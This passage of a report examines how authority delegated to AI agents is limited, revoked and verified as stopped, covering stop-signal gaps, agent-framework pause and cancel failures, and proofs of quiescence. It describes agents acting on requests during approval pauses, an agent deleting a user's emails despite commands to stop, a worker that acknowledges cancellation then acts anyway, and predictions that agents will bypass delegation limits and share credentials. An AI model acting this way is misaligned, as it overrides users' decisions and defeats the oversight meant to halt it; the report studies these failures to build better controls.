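| Restriction | Can software always decide whether a right can leak? |
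|---|---|
| Each command makes only one elementary change | Yes, but the problem is NP-complete, so the work can become impractical in large systems |
| No command creates subjects or objects | Yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder still |
| Commands never delete or destroy anything | No, unless each command also tests for only one right |
| Rights move only by the fixed rules of the take-grant model | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the system |

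Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved the results in the first two rows. Harrison and Ruzzo added the third in 1978, and Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder published the fourth in 1977. In the take-grant model, a subject can take rights from another subject or grant rights to it if the system links them appropriately, and the answer depends on which subjects are connected.

Agent systems fit these restrictions badly. Starting a sub-agent usually creates a subject and gives it authority in one step, which violates the first two. The take-grant model allows new subjects, but it can't express conditions such as "only under $500" or "only after the user has approved".

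Attenuated tokens avoid this difficulty. If authority passes only through tokens whose permissions can never grow, a permission missing from the first token can't appear in a later one, so nobody needs to search for leaks. The theorem still matters for everything around the tokens, such as administrators who add permissions and programs that create accounts. The confused deputy is harder to represent in the table, because no cell changes when the procurement agent pays on request. Representing it would require modeling the agent's willingness to help as a command that passes on the right to pay.

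The result rules out only a single method that works for every system. Engineers may still be able to prove that a particular company's set-up is safe. If a company caps the number of agents and accounts, there are only finitely many possible tables, and software could in principle search them all, though there would usually be far too many to search directly.

### Should a company forbid delegation?

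A company may want to limit hand-offs because so much can go wrong after one. SPKI, an early standard for permission certificates, put a do-not-delegate flag on every permission. Niyikiza's and Asor's token formats limit the length of a chain. Karp (2026) argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that such limits make systems less secure.

Setting a limit on delegation depth requires knowing how other organizations work. A maximum depth of three may suit every partner today but fail when one of them adds a countersigning step. Limits can also prevent attenuation. In Karp's example, a user at the maximum depth has permission to query and update a database, and wants to run a query with a program they don't fully trust. Passing on only the query permission would exceed the limit, so the user gives the program the full credential, which also lets it change the data.

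If users can't share the credential, they can forward the program's requests themselves. Either way, the log records only the user, not the program. Karp would replace the ban with a request, "please do not delegate", or with a policy on when to delegate. Users could break the policy if they gave a reason, and the company could use those reasons to improve it. Bucci and colleagues, whose draft Karp edited, mention an experimental system called Voluntary Oblivious Compliance, which warned users when a delegation broke company policy and let them justify it.

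Karp draws on years of consulting and offers no measurements. The figures on shared API keys showed that credential sharing is common, but much of it probably happens because sharing is quick, not because a rule blocked something better. NIST has reached a compatible conclusion, that consumers will keep sharing credentials unless the "secure path" is also the "easy path". Karp's strongest point is the database example, because it shows, without assuming anything about human nature, that a depth limit can forbid the exact step that would have reduced the risk.

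Making a reasonable request looks less effective with agents than with people. Karp expects most people to comply, but Bucci and colleagues expect agents to ignore restrictions on delegation and to share credentials more readily than people do, because punishment doesn't deter them. If that's right, a polite request won't restrain an agent, and a ban may lead it to look for a workaround. Karp therefore proposes an "Agent Policy Enforcer", an ordinary program that holds all the secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf. In its strictest form, the agent can reach other agents and services only through the enforcer. An agent that has no credentials can't share them, and the enforcer can block dangerous requests if somebody has written down which requests are dangerous.

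AAuth shows that a depth limit can still leave developers a permitted way to build longer workflows. Its sub-agents cannot have sub-agents of their own, but a longer workflow can use a series of independent agents, each with its own grant.

### The IETF and NIST in late 2026

Neither of the main standards efforts had settled how to enforce limits across organizations. At IETF 127 in San Francisco in November, the OAuth group met jointly with WIMSE, which works on identities for software running across several systems. According to Flanagan, who attended, they discussed whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. This matters when an agent starts a sub-agent, because the service may need to tell the two apart.

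A separate session, Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT), dealt more directly with delegation. It was a "Birds of a Feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to find out whether a subject deserves a working group. Flanagan thinks deciding when to use the new mechanisms, and how much information to send through them, will be at least as hard as designing them.

NIST started with identity. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards and good practice apply to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference session on 10 November about the next steps. NIST has also begun a series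 of posts, the second of which is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), and plans an online resource hub and further publications.

In the August post, NIST pointed to Transaction Tokens, an IETF draft for passing the details of an authorization along a series of calls, to help ensure that authority narrows as agents delegate. Transaction Tokens work within one trust domain, typically a single company, so they could help with delegation among the company's own three agents but not with delegation to the outside payment provider.

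### Sending the limits without the reasons

The outside payment provider needs little information to enforce the agent's limits. It could receive a signed statement that this agent may pay Acme up to 500 US dollars as a supplier deposit until noon on Wednesday. The provider can then refuse a payment of $1,800 or a payment to Birch without learning that the company wants to replace Birch.

Both companies would have to agree on the terms, and "supplier deposit" is harder to define than "$500". Bucci and colleagues suggest that organizations with a continuing relationship, such as those in one supply chain, form a federation. Each member would keep its own internal policies and translate them into a common set for dealings with the others. Global standards would cover more organizations, but companies fight over them and they are slow to develop. Payments are a sensible place to start, since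 banks and their customers already share account numbers, currencies and payment codes.

Every hop also needs a check, because checking the tokens at the end isn't enough. When a service uses its own authority on a caller's behalf, only that service can compare the request with what the caller was entitled to ask for. The payment processor can't see whether there was a flight, so the booking service has to confirm this before charging the card. Many older services make this harder because they look up permissions by the caller's identity. Bucci and colleagues expect the servers that connect agents to such services to fall back on the identity of the user who wrote the prompt. If they do, all the narrowing along the chain is lost.

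A proof of attenuation can reveal too much. In Niyikiza's format, the agent presents the whole chain, so the payment provider would also see that the coordinating agent may spend $10,000 and that Cedar is on the list of suppliers. A macaroon exposes the same facts because it carries every restriction in readable form. If Acme owned the final service, it would learn how much room it had to raise its price.

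Token exchange hides the earlier limits, because the company's authorization server can issue a fresh token that contains only the last set. The provider then has to trust that the server compared the old token with the new one. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it, could in principle remove the need for that trust, but it would require more computation and more complicated software. For two companies with a contract, the fresh token is probably good enough. The provider already moves the company's money on the company's instructions, and the company bears the loss if its server issues a token that is too broad.

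## What keeps running after authority is withdrawn?

When the user in the onboarding example cancels the task, the authorization server can immediately refuse to issue new tokens, and the payment service may receive notice within seconds that the old ones are no longer valid. Most stop controls likewise prevent an agent from starting new work but do little about work that a service has already accepted.

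### What each stop signal does

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) compares several of the available signals by what each establishes. The table below adds expiry, introspection, and notices sent through the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol (CAEP), a standard for telling services about changes such as a disabled account.

| Signal | What it does | What can still continue |
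|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The token stops working at a time the server fixed in advance | Anything the agent starts before then, and work a service has already accepted |
| Token revocation | The authorization server marks one token as invalid | Tokens derived from it, services that rely on an earlier answer, and accepted work |
| Introspection | The service asks the authorization server whether a token is still active | Work the service accepted after an earlier "yes" |
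| CAEP event | A server notifies services of a change | Everything, if no system reports the change or the service doesn't act on it |
| Task cancellation | A controller asks another agent or a tool to stop | The task itself, until the recipient acts, and anything it has passed on |
| Killing the process | The operating system ends one program | Remote tasks, queued jobs and credentials held elsewhere |

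A successful reply to a cancellation request is easily mistaken for confirmation that the work has stopped. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), cancelling a task changes its recorded state, but the work itself may continue for a while. Agent2Agent (A2A), the protocol for agents from different developers, defines cancellation as an attempt and doesn't guarantee that all the underlying work has stopped. Zhu and Wang think both choices are right, since a remote task may already be impossible to undo.

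The other common difficulty is that no system detects that the task is over. McGuinness imagines a board approving a presentation at 2:00 p.m. while the finance chief's research agent is still pulling confidential figures for it at 2:05. CAEP is working, but the end of a board meeting doesn't generate an event for it to send. Credential management can prolong the problem, for example when a scheduled rotation at 3 a.m. gives an agent fresh credentials for a mission cancelled the previous afternoon.

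A mission record would help with the rotation. In McGuinness's *The Mission Model*, the server checks the mission's state before it refreshes or exchanges a token, so an agent can't renew its access once the mission has ended, although somebody still has to end it.

### An export that goes ahead anyway

Even a prompt and correct revocation can come too late. In an example from McGuinness, a user finds out that an agent is about to run a bulk data export that the user never authorized, and ends the mission. The system is AAuth, where the person server handles this. The clock times below are illustrative:

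| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent obtains a token for the export service, valid for one hour |
| 10:01:58 | The agent requests the export. The service checks the token, accepts the request and puts the job in a queue |
| 10:02:00 | The user ends the mission. The person server marks it as terminated and stops issuing tokens for it |
| 10:02:01 | The person server tells the export service to revoke the agent's token |
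| 10:02:02 | The service records the revocation and confirms it |
| 10:02:10 | The agent sends another request, and the service refuses it |
| 10:20:00 | The export job reaches the front of the queue and runs |

Every revocation step succeeded, but the export still ran because the service checked the token only when it accepted the job. The program that takes jobs from the queue typically uses the service's own access to the data, so it can run them without checking the agent's token again.

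Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Here the authority was withdrawn between the check at 10:01:58 and the use at 10:20:00. Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, see the same pattern throughout delegated authority: systems check it when they issue a credential or open a session, but the conditions that justified it may have changed by the time the agent acts. An agent keeps going unless something stops it, whereas a person who loses authority halfway through a task usually stops.

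Checking again at 10:20 would have prevented this export. It wouldn't remove the race entirely, because the user might press the button just as the data starts to leave. A request and a revocation can be concurrent, meaning that neither could have influenced the other, and faster messages shorten that overlap without eliminating it. Bucci and colleagues therefore care less about how quickly a revocation travels than about whether the service has to check the current state before it acts. In this example, that check would shorten the window from 18 minutes to perhaps a few milliseconds.

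The export service also needs a rule for whether to run or hold the job if it can't reach the person server for the second check at 10:20. Bucci and colleagues observe that most systems continue in this situation. They recommend refusing by default, with explicit exceptions where stopping is more dangerous, such as emergency access.

### How long the exposure can last

A company can estimate its worst case by adding up delays. Let L be the lifetime of a token, C the time for which a service reuses an earlier decision without checking again, and Q the longest time a job can wait in the queue. If nobody revokes anything and the agent obtained its token just before the mission ended, the last unwanted job can start as late as

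L + C + Q

after the end of the mission. This assumes that the service may reuse a decision even after the token has expired, as a badly configured cache can allow. Take a one-hour token, a five-minute cache and a queue of up to 30 minutes. The table also shows three ways to reduce the total:

| Arrangement | Sum in minutes | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens, no revocation | 60 + 5 + 30 | 95 minutes |
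| Five-minute tokens, no revocation | 5 + 5 + 30 | 40 minutes |
| One-hour tokens, revoked at the service within one minute | 1 + 5 + 30 | 36 minutes |
| The same, with another check before each job starts | 1 + 5 | 6 minutes |

Short-lived tokens are the usual advice, and they help a good deal here. Hardt points out that a one-hour token also lets every party that helped issue it decide again each hour, with revocation as an additional layer. But neither short-lived tokens nor prompt revocation shortens the 30 minutes in the queue. If the job is a payment run scheduled for the end of the month, Q is measured in weeks and the other two terms hardly matter.

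Delegation can also lengthen L. Suppose the coordinating agent's token is about to expire, and another company's authorization server, which hasn't been notified of the cancellation, exchanges it for a new one-hour token. Unless that server copies the earlier expiry time, the exposure grows by nearly an hour. A third token obtained in the same way would bring the worst case in the first row to 215 minutes. Niyikiza's rule that a child token must expire no later than its parent prevents this.

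McGuinness notes that a copied AAuth token is useless without the agent's private key, so the main risk in the remaining window comes from the agent itself.

### Work that outlives the agent

Killing the agent's process would not have stopped the export either. Zhu and Wang use the word carrier for anything that can preserve or exercise authority after the program that created it has gone. In the onboarding chain, the carriers might include:

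- a sub-agent on another company's servers, with its own token;
- a scheduled job that checks for unpaid Acme invoices every Monday;
- a webhook, which is an instruction to call a given web address when something happens, and which might start a new agent whenever Acme uploads an invoice;
- a reservation at the payment provider, which has set aside $400 and will complete the payment later without looking at any token;
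- a retry record, which makes a service repeat a request that seems to have failed.

When authority is withdrawn, the steps needed to stop a task depend on how far it has got. A company can usually discard a task that an agent has only proposed. Once a service has accepted the task, it may have to be removed from a queue. If the task is running, the agent may already have passed credentials to other agents, and a task that is about to finish may complete before the cancellation arrives.

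Zhu and Wang show that an agent's work can continue after the agent appears to have been stopped. In their example, an agent puts a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with a provider. The controller then gets a successful reply to its cancellation request, revokes the agent's token and sees the process exit. All three observations are correct, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a payment.

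Zhou and Zhang point out that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. For example, if the payment service completes a payment but its confirmation gets lost, the agent can't tell whether the supplier has the money, and a retry could pay the supplier twice. They also note that cached results can remain available after access to their source is lost, so an agent that had already read Acme's contract could keep using its terms after losing access to the file.

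### Pause and cancel buttons in agent frameworks

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the agent's steps and offers controls to pause for approval, cancel a run or set a time limit. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested these controls in six widely used open-source frameworks. Khan wrote small programs that used no language model and recorded the exact moment when each action took effect. Before running each test, Khan defined what would count as a failure. Every framework failed at least one:

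| Failure | What happens | Where Khan reproduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling leak | An action on a parallel branch takes effect while the run waits for approval | LangGraph in Python and JavaScript, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK |
| Double execution | An action from before the approval pause runs again afterwards | LangGraph in Python and JavaScript |
| Cancellation orphan | An action takes effect after the framework has reported the run as cancelled | All six, including CrewAI |
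| Timeout zombie | An action takes effect after the framework has reported a timeout | LangGraph in Python and JavaScript, Microsoft Agent Framework |

CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause to test. Its time limits fail in a different way, since it reports a timeout only once the late work has finished.

The sibling leak is the most serious of these failures. Suppose one branch of the onboarding workflow asks the user to approve a new supplier account, while a parallel branch pays a deposit. The pause stops only the branch that asked, so the deposit goes out before the user can reject the account. Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find out when this happens. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the pause took effect during the pause, but none of the 694 scheduled later did.

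Whether cancellation works can depend on how a tool runs, which the person cancelling would never see. In three of the Python frameworks, cancellation stopped tools written as asynchronous code, which the framework can interrupt while they wait, but the same tools continued when they ran on a separate thread.

Khan then let four models plan the actions. Each did 300 runs in LangGraph, on three tasks that tended to produce the leak:

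| Model | Runs with an action during the approval pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0 |

There were 215 leaks in 1,200 runs. The action leaked whenever a model requested it together with other calls in one turn, which is close to inevitable given how LangGraph schedules parallel branches. When Khan sent every action through a gate outside the framework, none took effect during a pause.

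The 18% rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, because Khan chose the tasks for their tendency to leak. On τ-bench, an independent benchmark of customer-service tasks, two models mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. None of the 71 batches containing an action that needed approval also contained a harmless lookup. But when Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. These models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may group their actions differently, but the framework tests don't depend on the model.

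Khan also collected 13 public reports of similar failures: five on parallel approvals, six on repeated execution and two on cancellation. None of the five reports on parallel approvals describes an action that took effect while the user was deciding, so the evidence for that harm comes from the experiments.

Sturdier software solves only part of the problem. In Khan's tests, Temporal, an engine that keeps a journal of completed steps, did not repeat finished work. But it let a parallel action run while another branch waited for approval, and a cancelled tool finished its work unless it regularly reported back to the engine. Temporal's documentation describes this cancellation behaviour and includes no guarantee that waiting in one branch will pause the others.

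### A stop command that failed

A user's command to stop can also fail because the agent doesn't follow it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but not to act on them until she approved. It had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. When she connected it to her main inbox, it started deleting messages, and she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

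TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails despite repeated commands to stop. Both accounts rest on what Yue reported. She attributed the failure to compaction, in which software condenses a long conversation to fit within the amount of text the model can process. The instruction to wait was lost in the process.

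Her commands from the phone could work only if the agent obeyed them. Stopping it at the computer didn't require its cooperation, and presumably worked because the agent was sending the deletions from there one at a time. If it had submitted a single bulk deletion to the mail service, or given the job to a sub-agent elsewhere, reaching the Mac mini might not have helped. For a user away from the machine, withdrawing the agent's access at the mail service is more dependable, although a bulk deletion already in the queue could still go ahead, like the export.

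### Stopping work that someone else authorized

If a company responds to an incident like this by shutting down everything connected with the cancelled task, it may also stop work that nobody cancelled. Disabling the reconciliation agent, for example, would stop the accounts department's month-end close.

Liu, Yu and Jiang designed *VERA* to withdraw one delegation at a time. They treat the agents as points in a graph, with an arrow, or edge, for each delegation. Write G for the graph and reach(G) for all the agents that some unbroken series of arrows connects to a trusted starting point, such as the user or the accounts department. Revoking the edge e should remove authority from

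T(e) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})

T(e) is the set of agents that had authority before edge e was removed and have none afterwards, because every route to them used that edge. The reconciliation agent has one route through the procurement agent and another from the accounts department. Removing the edge from the procurement agent leaves the second route, so the reconciliation agent remains authorized and T(e) is empty.

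Simpler methods can disable too many agents or too few. A tree cascade disables the agent at the end of the revoked edge and everything below it, so it would stop the month-end close. If the reconciliation agent had passed onboarding work to an agent at the outside payment provider, a cascade that covers only the company's own agents would leave that agent active after it lost its only source of authority.

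When delegations end simultaneously, software has to remove all of their edges from the graph before working out which agents still have authority. Suppose the accounts department withdraws its delegation at the same moment as the procurement agent's delegation ends. Software that considers each edge separately finds another route both times and disables no agents.

Liu, Yu and Jiang tested the design by running 25 combinations of LangGraph workflow and input 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had several parents, and in eight, agents were shared across organizations. VERA produced a correct and checkable result in all 500 runs. In all 320 cases where a shared agent had another source of authority, VERA kept the agent running, whereas a tree cascade would have disabled it. In larger, artificially generated graphs, a tree cascade wrongly disabled between 6 and 80 agents per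 withdrawal on average, depending on the size and shape of the graph. Those graphs are stress tests, so the figures don't indicate the likely damage at a real company.

The formula assumes that any one source of authority is enough. If a payment needs approval from both procurement and accounts, losing either approval should stop it, so VERA would need a different rule. Liu, Yu and Jiang also leave out the time a revocation takes to reach everyone, so a service can apply the formula correctly to an outdated graph.

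The onboarding example has a more basic problem, because VERA determines which agents keep their authority, but the reconciliation agent may still have the cancelled Acme payment on its list. It could finish that payment using the authority it holds for the month-end close. Zhu and Wang warn about this kind of laundering. Their design lets an agent continue work under a different authority only after a new decision that this authority covers exactly that work, and it records the change in a receipt. With this check, the agent could continue the month-end close but should not be able to pay the deposit for Acme.

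### Pausing a task and cancelling it

A service also needs to know why a task has stopped, and the current designs record this in different detail:

| Design | Mission states |
|---|---|
| AAuth | Active, terminated |
| Mission-Bound OAuth draft, July 2026 | Active, revoked, expired |
| McGuinness's earlier *Mission-Bound OAuth* series | Active, suspended, completed, revoked, expired |

In his review of AAuth, McGuinness describes a compliance officer who wants to pause a financial task that has been running for three days while she investigates. AAuth only lets her end the mission. It shows the agents and services only that the mission has terminated, so each has to decide for itself whether to abandon its work, save its progress or finish. The signal would be the same if the task had succeeded or if somebody had caught the agent breaking the rules.

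He suggests that these situations call for different behaviour:

| Why the task stopped | What should happen to existing work |
|---|---|
| Completed | Outstanding tokens may run out normally |
| Suspended for review | Services hold the work without abandoning it |
| Cancelled | Services undo the work where they can |
| Policy violation | Everything stops at once, and services reject even unexpired tokens |
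| Deadline passed | Work under existing tokens may finish, but nothing new starts |

Suppose the payment provider has reserved $400 for Acme, and a document request to Acme is waiting in a queue. If the user pauses the onboarding for a day, the provider should keep the reservation and the document service should hold the request. If the user cancels, the provider should release the money and the document service should delete the request. A provider that mistakes a pause for a cancellation releases the money, and the agent has to start again. Mistaking a cancellation for a pause is worse, because the payment stays in the system and may go out when somebody clears the backlog.

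Hardt has a practical reason for keeping only two states, as the September version of AAuth still does. The person server cannot contact agents, so an agent with a suspended mission would have to keep polling it for a change that might never come. AAuth instead recommends ending the mission and approving a new one when work can resume. This is simple and safe for new requests, but it leaves the reserved $400 with a mission that no longer exists. McGuinness accepts that every extra state makes the protocol harder to implement and gives vendors more cases to agree on.

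McGuinness's own July draft is nearly as sparse. Revoking a mission stops the server from issuing or refreshing tokens. Suspension and push notifications are in optional companion documents, so a service that implements only the core must query the server or wait for a token to expire to detect a change. McGuinness considers this sufficient for low-risk work with short-lived tokens and narrow permissions. For agents that take consequential actions, he wants another layer that checks each action as it happens.

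Even with a standard "suspended" state, the payment provider would still have to decide where to hold payments, how long to hold them, and what to do about reservations that lapse during the pause. It would also have to make sure that its own queue stops, since Khan's tests show that a system can report a pause while a parallel part of the same job keeps running.

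## What would show that a revoked task can have no further effect?

After the user cancels the onboarding, an auditor might ask whether anything started under it can still happen. A log of successful cancellations can't be used to settle this, because the payment provider may still have a payment in its queue. Zhu and Wang instead require every service that could act to install a barrier against the withdrawn authority, account for the work it had already accepted, and report on both. They proved that this evidence is enough under demanding assumptions, but have tested the method only locally, with no outside provider.

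They call the result root-scoped quiescence. A root is a source of authority, such as the accounts department or the user who approved the onboarding. Quiescence means authority withdrawn from one root has no remaining path to a new effect. Agents can keep working under other roots.

### A revocation that arrived but did nothing

In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) measured what happens when a revocation notice reaches a company but not the software that enforces it. They set up 16 cloud machines, including eight gateways through which agents reached a file service and a database. Two receivers each passed revocation notices on to four gateways. The researchers then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver stored the notice and reported success, but its gateways never got it. Of the 225 calls made after the revocation, 112 went through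 and changed files or database records.

The result was the same in all 30 rounds and when the researchers repeated the experiment on a second set of machines. Once they restored the link, the gateways refused every call. The 50% figure only reflects the share of calls they had assigned to the cut-off gateways, so it isn't a failure rate to expect in practice.

They also gave an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini ten tasks and revoked its access after its first tool call. The gateways refused all 31 of the agent's later calls when the revocation reached them. When it reached only the receivers, the agent made 344 more calls, which caused 145 changes.

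Liu and colleagues would call a revocation complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and a separate check of the files and database has found no later changes. They compared this rule with two weaker ones on eight test cases, in only one of which the revocation was complete. Relying on the receiver's confirmation wrongly counted the other seven as complete. Relying on the gateways' confirmations wrongly counted five as complete, and the full rule made no such errors.

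Their verdict covers a chosen set of calls over a fixed period. In the earlier example, the data export ran 18 minutes after the user ended the mission, so a ten-minute check would have missed it. Zhu and Wang want a verdict that also covers what happens after the check ends.

### From cancellation to verdict

In their design, each root has a number called an epoch, and every grant records the epoch it came from. Suppose the user's authority for the onboarding is in epoch 7. Cancelling it then works like this:

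1. The authorization server retires epoch 7 and moves the root to epoch 8. In the same transaction, it fixes a list of the services that could act under the old epoch and a list of the messages already sent between them.
2. From then on, the server refuses to issue, renew or enlarge any authority under epoch 7. The new epoch grants nothing until the user approves something again.
3. Each listed service installs a fence, a barrier after which it refuses anything that relies on epoch 7. For outstanding work that it accepted before the fence, it produces a receipt identifying the exact operation.
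4. The services account for every message in transit. Each message has a unique identifier and must have exactly one outcome: the recipient accepted it as a listed piece of work, a fence rejected it, or it passed a deadline that the service enforces.
5. Each service signs a report on its fence, the work it held and what became of that work.
6. A verifier checks that the reports concern the same cancellation, cover every listed service and leave no message unexplained. It then issues a verdict.

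Retiring the epoch only stops new authority from being issued. The reconciliation agent can still use a grant it already has until the payment provider installs its fence, so the provider might accept a payment a second after the user cancels. The provider records the payment and the fence in one local sequence, so their order is clear even if the company's and provider's clocks disagree.

Write c for the moment the server retires the epoch, b for the fence at a given service, and k for any operation under the old authority that the service accepted after c or still had outstanding at c. With ≺ meaning "happened before", the verifier needs, at every service,

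c ≺ b and k ≺ b

and a receipt for each k. If T is the list of messages fixed in step 1, it also needs

messages sent = T = messages with a final outcome

where each identifier appears exactly once in each list. Matching identifiers is safer than comparing totals, because one lost message and one duplicate would leave the totals equal.

Without the message check, accurate reports could together lead to a false conclusion. Suppose the company's purchasing system sends a payment order and then reports that it has no work left. The payment provider reports an empty queue a moment before the order arrives. Both reports are true, but the payment can still go out.

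Computer scientists studied the same difficulty in the 1980s as termination detection, the problem of establishing that a computation spread over several machines has finished. Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published one method in 1980, and Friedemann Mattern later developed methods that count messages. Zhu and Wang borrow the central lesson, that idle machines are little evidence that work has finished while a message is in transit. But they need to know whether a particular task can still have an effect, which can't be determined just by checking whether programs are idle. The reconciliation agent may be busy with the month-end close after the onboarding has become quiescent, and every program may be idle while a scheduled job is still due to pay Acme on Monday.

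### Where the fence has to go

A fence applied only when the service accepts jobs would not have stopped the export, because the service had already accepted this one. Under Zhu and Wang's definitions, that acceptance would let the service count the job as committed before the fence and issue a correct receipt. The verifier could then declare the mission quiescent, even though the export would still run at 10:20. The receipt would at least show that the export was coming. To prevent the export, the service would have to apply the fence when a job leaves the queue.

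*When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls the last point at which an effect can still be prevented the effect frontier. An experiment with Kafka, widely used software that passes records between programs through servers called brokers, showed that this point is easy to misidentify. Santos-Grueiro deleted a program's permission to write and waited until every broker had applied the deletion. A request that a broker had authorized earlier could still write its record. The original analysis had correctly shown that the brokers would authorize no new requests, but it did not cover the write that follows authorization.

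The repair, called Effect Fence, records which version of the permission a broker checked for each request, and counts the request as active until its write finishes. When an administrator revokes the permission, the fence blocks new requests under the old version and waits for the active ones to finish. It reports success only after every broker has also confirmed the deletion. Unwanted writes occurred in all 10 trials with Kafka's ordinary deletion and in none of the 10 with Effect Fence.

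With 32 simultaneous writers, the full version reduced throughput by 19% and added 89 milliseconds to the slowest 1% of requests. With 128 writers, it reduced throughput by 15% and added 2 milliseconds. These figures are rough because Santos-Grueiro didn't control what else the test machines were doing. The fence usually closed within about 20 milliseconds of the deletion if the brokers' confirmations were up to date, but it took about five seconds after a broker restarted. Unrelated work continued while the fence waited. The prototype covers only simple writes to a fixed set of brokers.

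### Work that two people have authorized

Cancelling the onboarding shouldn't stop work that the accounts department also needs. For each piece of work, Zhu and Wang record every smallest set of roots that would be enough to authorize it, and which of those sets the work is currently using. Here are three jobs the reconciliation agent might have, with the user and the accounts department as the two roots:

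| Job | Sets of roots that would be enough | After the user's authority ends |
|---|---|---|
| Match Acme's invoices against the ledger | {user} or {accounts} | Can continue if it switches to {accounts} |
| Pay Acme's deposit | {user} | Must stop |
| Change Acme's bank details | {user, accounts} | Must stop, because accounts alone isn't enough |

The first job still needs the new decision and receipt that keep an agent from relabelling the deposit as month-end work. The decision must use the accounts department's current epoch, and the switch must happen in one step. Sub-agents don't inherit the switch, so each needs its own receipt unless the same transaction covers it.

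### Three verdicts

The verifier can reach one of three conclusions:

- quiescent: every listed service has a fence, and the reports account for all the old work and messages;
- not quiescent: the evidence identifies something still live, such as an open job, or an operation that a service accepted after its fence;
- indeterminate: the evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, and nobody has found anything live.

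With only two verdicts, the verifier would have to treat missing evidence as proof of either safety or danger. Missing evidence and a live job should also lead to different responses. If the payment provider reports an open job, somebody can ask it to close the job. If the provider doesn't answer, somebody has to restore contact or isolate the service. When one service reports a live job and another is silent, the verdict is "not quiescent", because one live job is enough for that verdict.

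A timeout never counts as success. If the provider hasn't replied after an hour, it may have paid Acme, refused the payment or kept it in a queue behind a broken connection. Waiting longer doesn't distinguish these cases. Zhu and Wang likewise rule out exhausted retries, a majority vote or an agent's own statement that it has stopped as proof. A deadline counts only if the service itself refuses the work after the deadline.

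### The local tests

Zhu and Wang tested the design with a worker program that had already scheduled an action. They told the worker to cancel. It acknowledged the cancellation and then submitted the action anyway, as a remote task might. Only the controls around the worker changed:

| Controls | Late action accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancellation alone | 2 of 2 |
| Cancellation, epoch retired, no fence | 1 of 1 |
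| Cancellation, epoch retired, fence installed | 0 of 2 |

The fence was decisive because the worker had scheduled its action before any of the controls took effect. The fence also worked after a restart and against a second program that had loaded its records before the cancellation. Other cases covered missing fences, open jobs, messages in transit and a switch to a second root. All 17 cases gave the expected result.

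A separately written checker agreed on all 17 recorded runs. Zhu and Wang then altered the records in 44 ways, for example by making a message appear to have been sent after the cancellation. They recomputed the hashes so that each altered record looked intact. The checker rejected all 44 because the events no longer fitted the rules.

All of these tests ran locally, recorded their "effects" as entries in a test ledger, and used no outside company's service. They show that the software follows the design in the situations its developers chose, but not that a payment provider could install such a fence or report accurately on its queue.

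### What the proof takes for granted

The proof covers far more situations than the tests. Zhu and Wang proved that, if their assumptions hold, no listed service will accept a new operation under the retired authority after the verifier declares a root quiescent. This holds even with crashes, repeated messages and races between cancellation and payment. Three of the assumptions will be hard to meet in practice.

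The list of services has to be complete. If the procurement agent had also ordered something through an unlisted supplier's website, every report could be correct and the order would still arrive. The protocol doesn't search for missing services. Santos-Grueiro's checker has the same limit. It gives no verdict when evidence for a listed path is missing, but it can't detect an unlisted path. A company could reduce the risk by forcing all its agents' traffic through gateways it controls, though it would still depend on its partners' lists.

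Fences also have to work as reported. A signature establishes which company made a report, but the company could be lying or mistaken. Santos-Grueiro showed how an honest mistake could happen in NATS, another messaging system. After an administrator cleared a queue, NATS correctly reported no stored or pending messages. But it had already handed one message to an application, which then published the result in all 30 trials. When the system waited for the application to finish before reporting success, none of 30 trials produced a late result. Liu and colleagues independently check files and database records, which gives some protection against bad reports. For payments, the company could compare the provider's report with its own bank statement.

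Finally, every service has to provide usable evidence. Zhu and Wang call a service opaque if it offers no reliable query, fence, enforced expiry or final receipt, and they show that nobody can certify such a service as quiescent. Suppose the service either has nothing left to do or has one delayed payment. The verifier receives the same evidence in both cases, so it must give the same verdict. Declaring the service quiescent would be wrong if the payment is still pending, but a verifier that never does so can't confirm that a finished service is finished. More computing power or a cleverer verifier would not help, so the right verdict is "indeterminate".

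A single opaque service prevents the whole task from receiving the certificate. The proof that a certificate eventually arrives also assumes, in effect, that every service recovers and every message eventually reaches an outcome. If a payment provider goes out of business, the onboarding could stay indeterminate forever.

The certificate doesn't undo anything either. If the provider paid Acme $400 just before installing its fence, the money stays with Acme and the payment gets a receipt. A refund would be a new action and would need new authority, because the user's old authority no longer permits anything. Similarly, developers of software for long transactions write a separate compensating step for each action they may need to reverse.

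### Cheaper ways to shorten the delay

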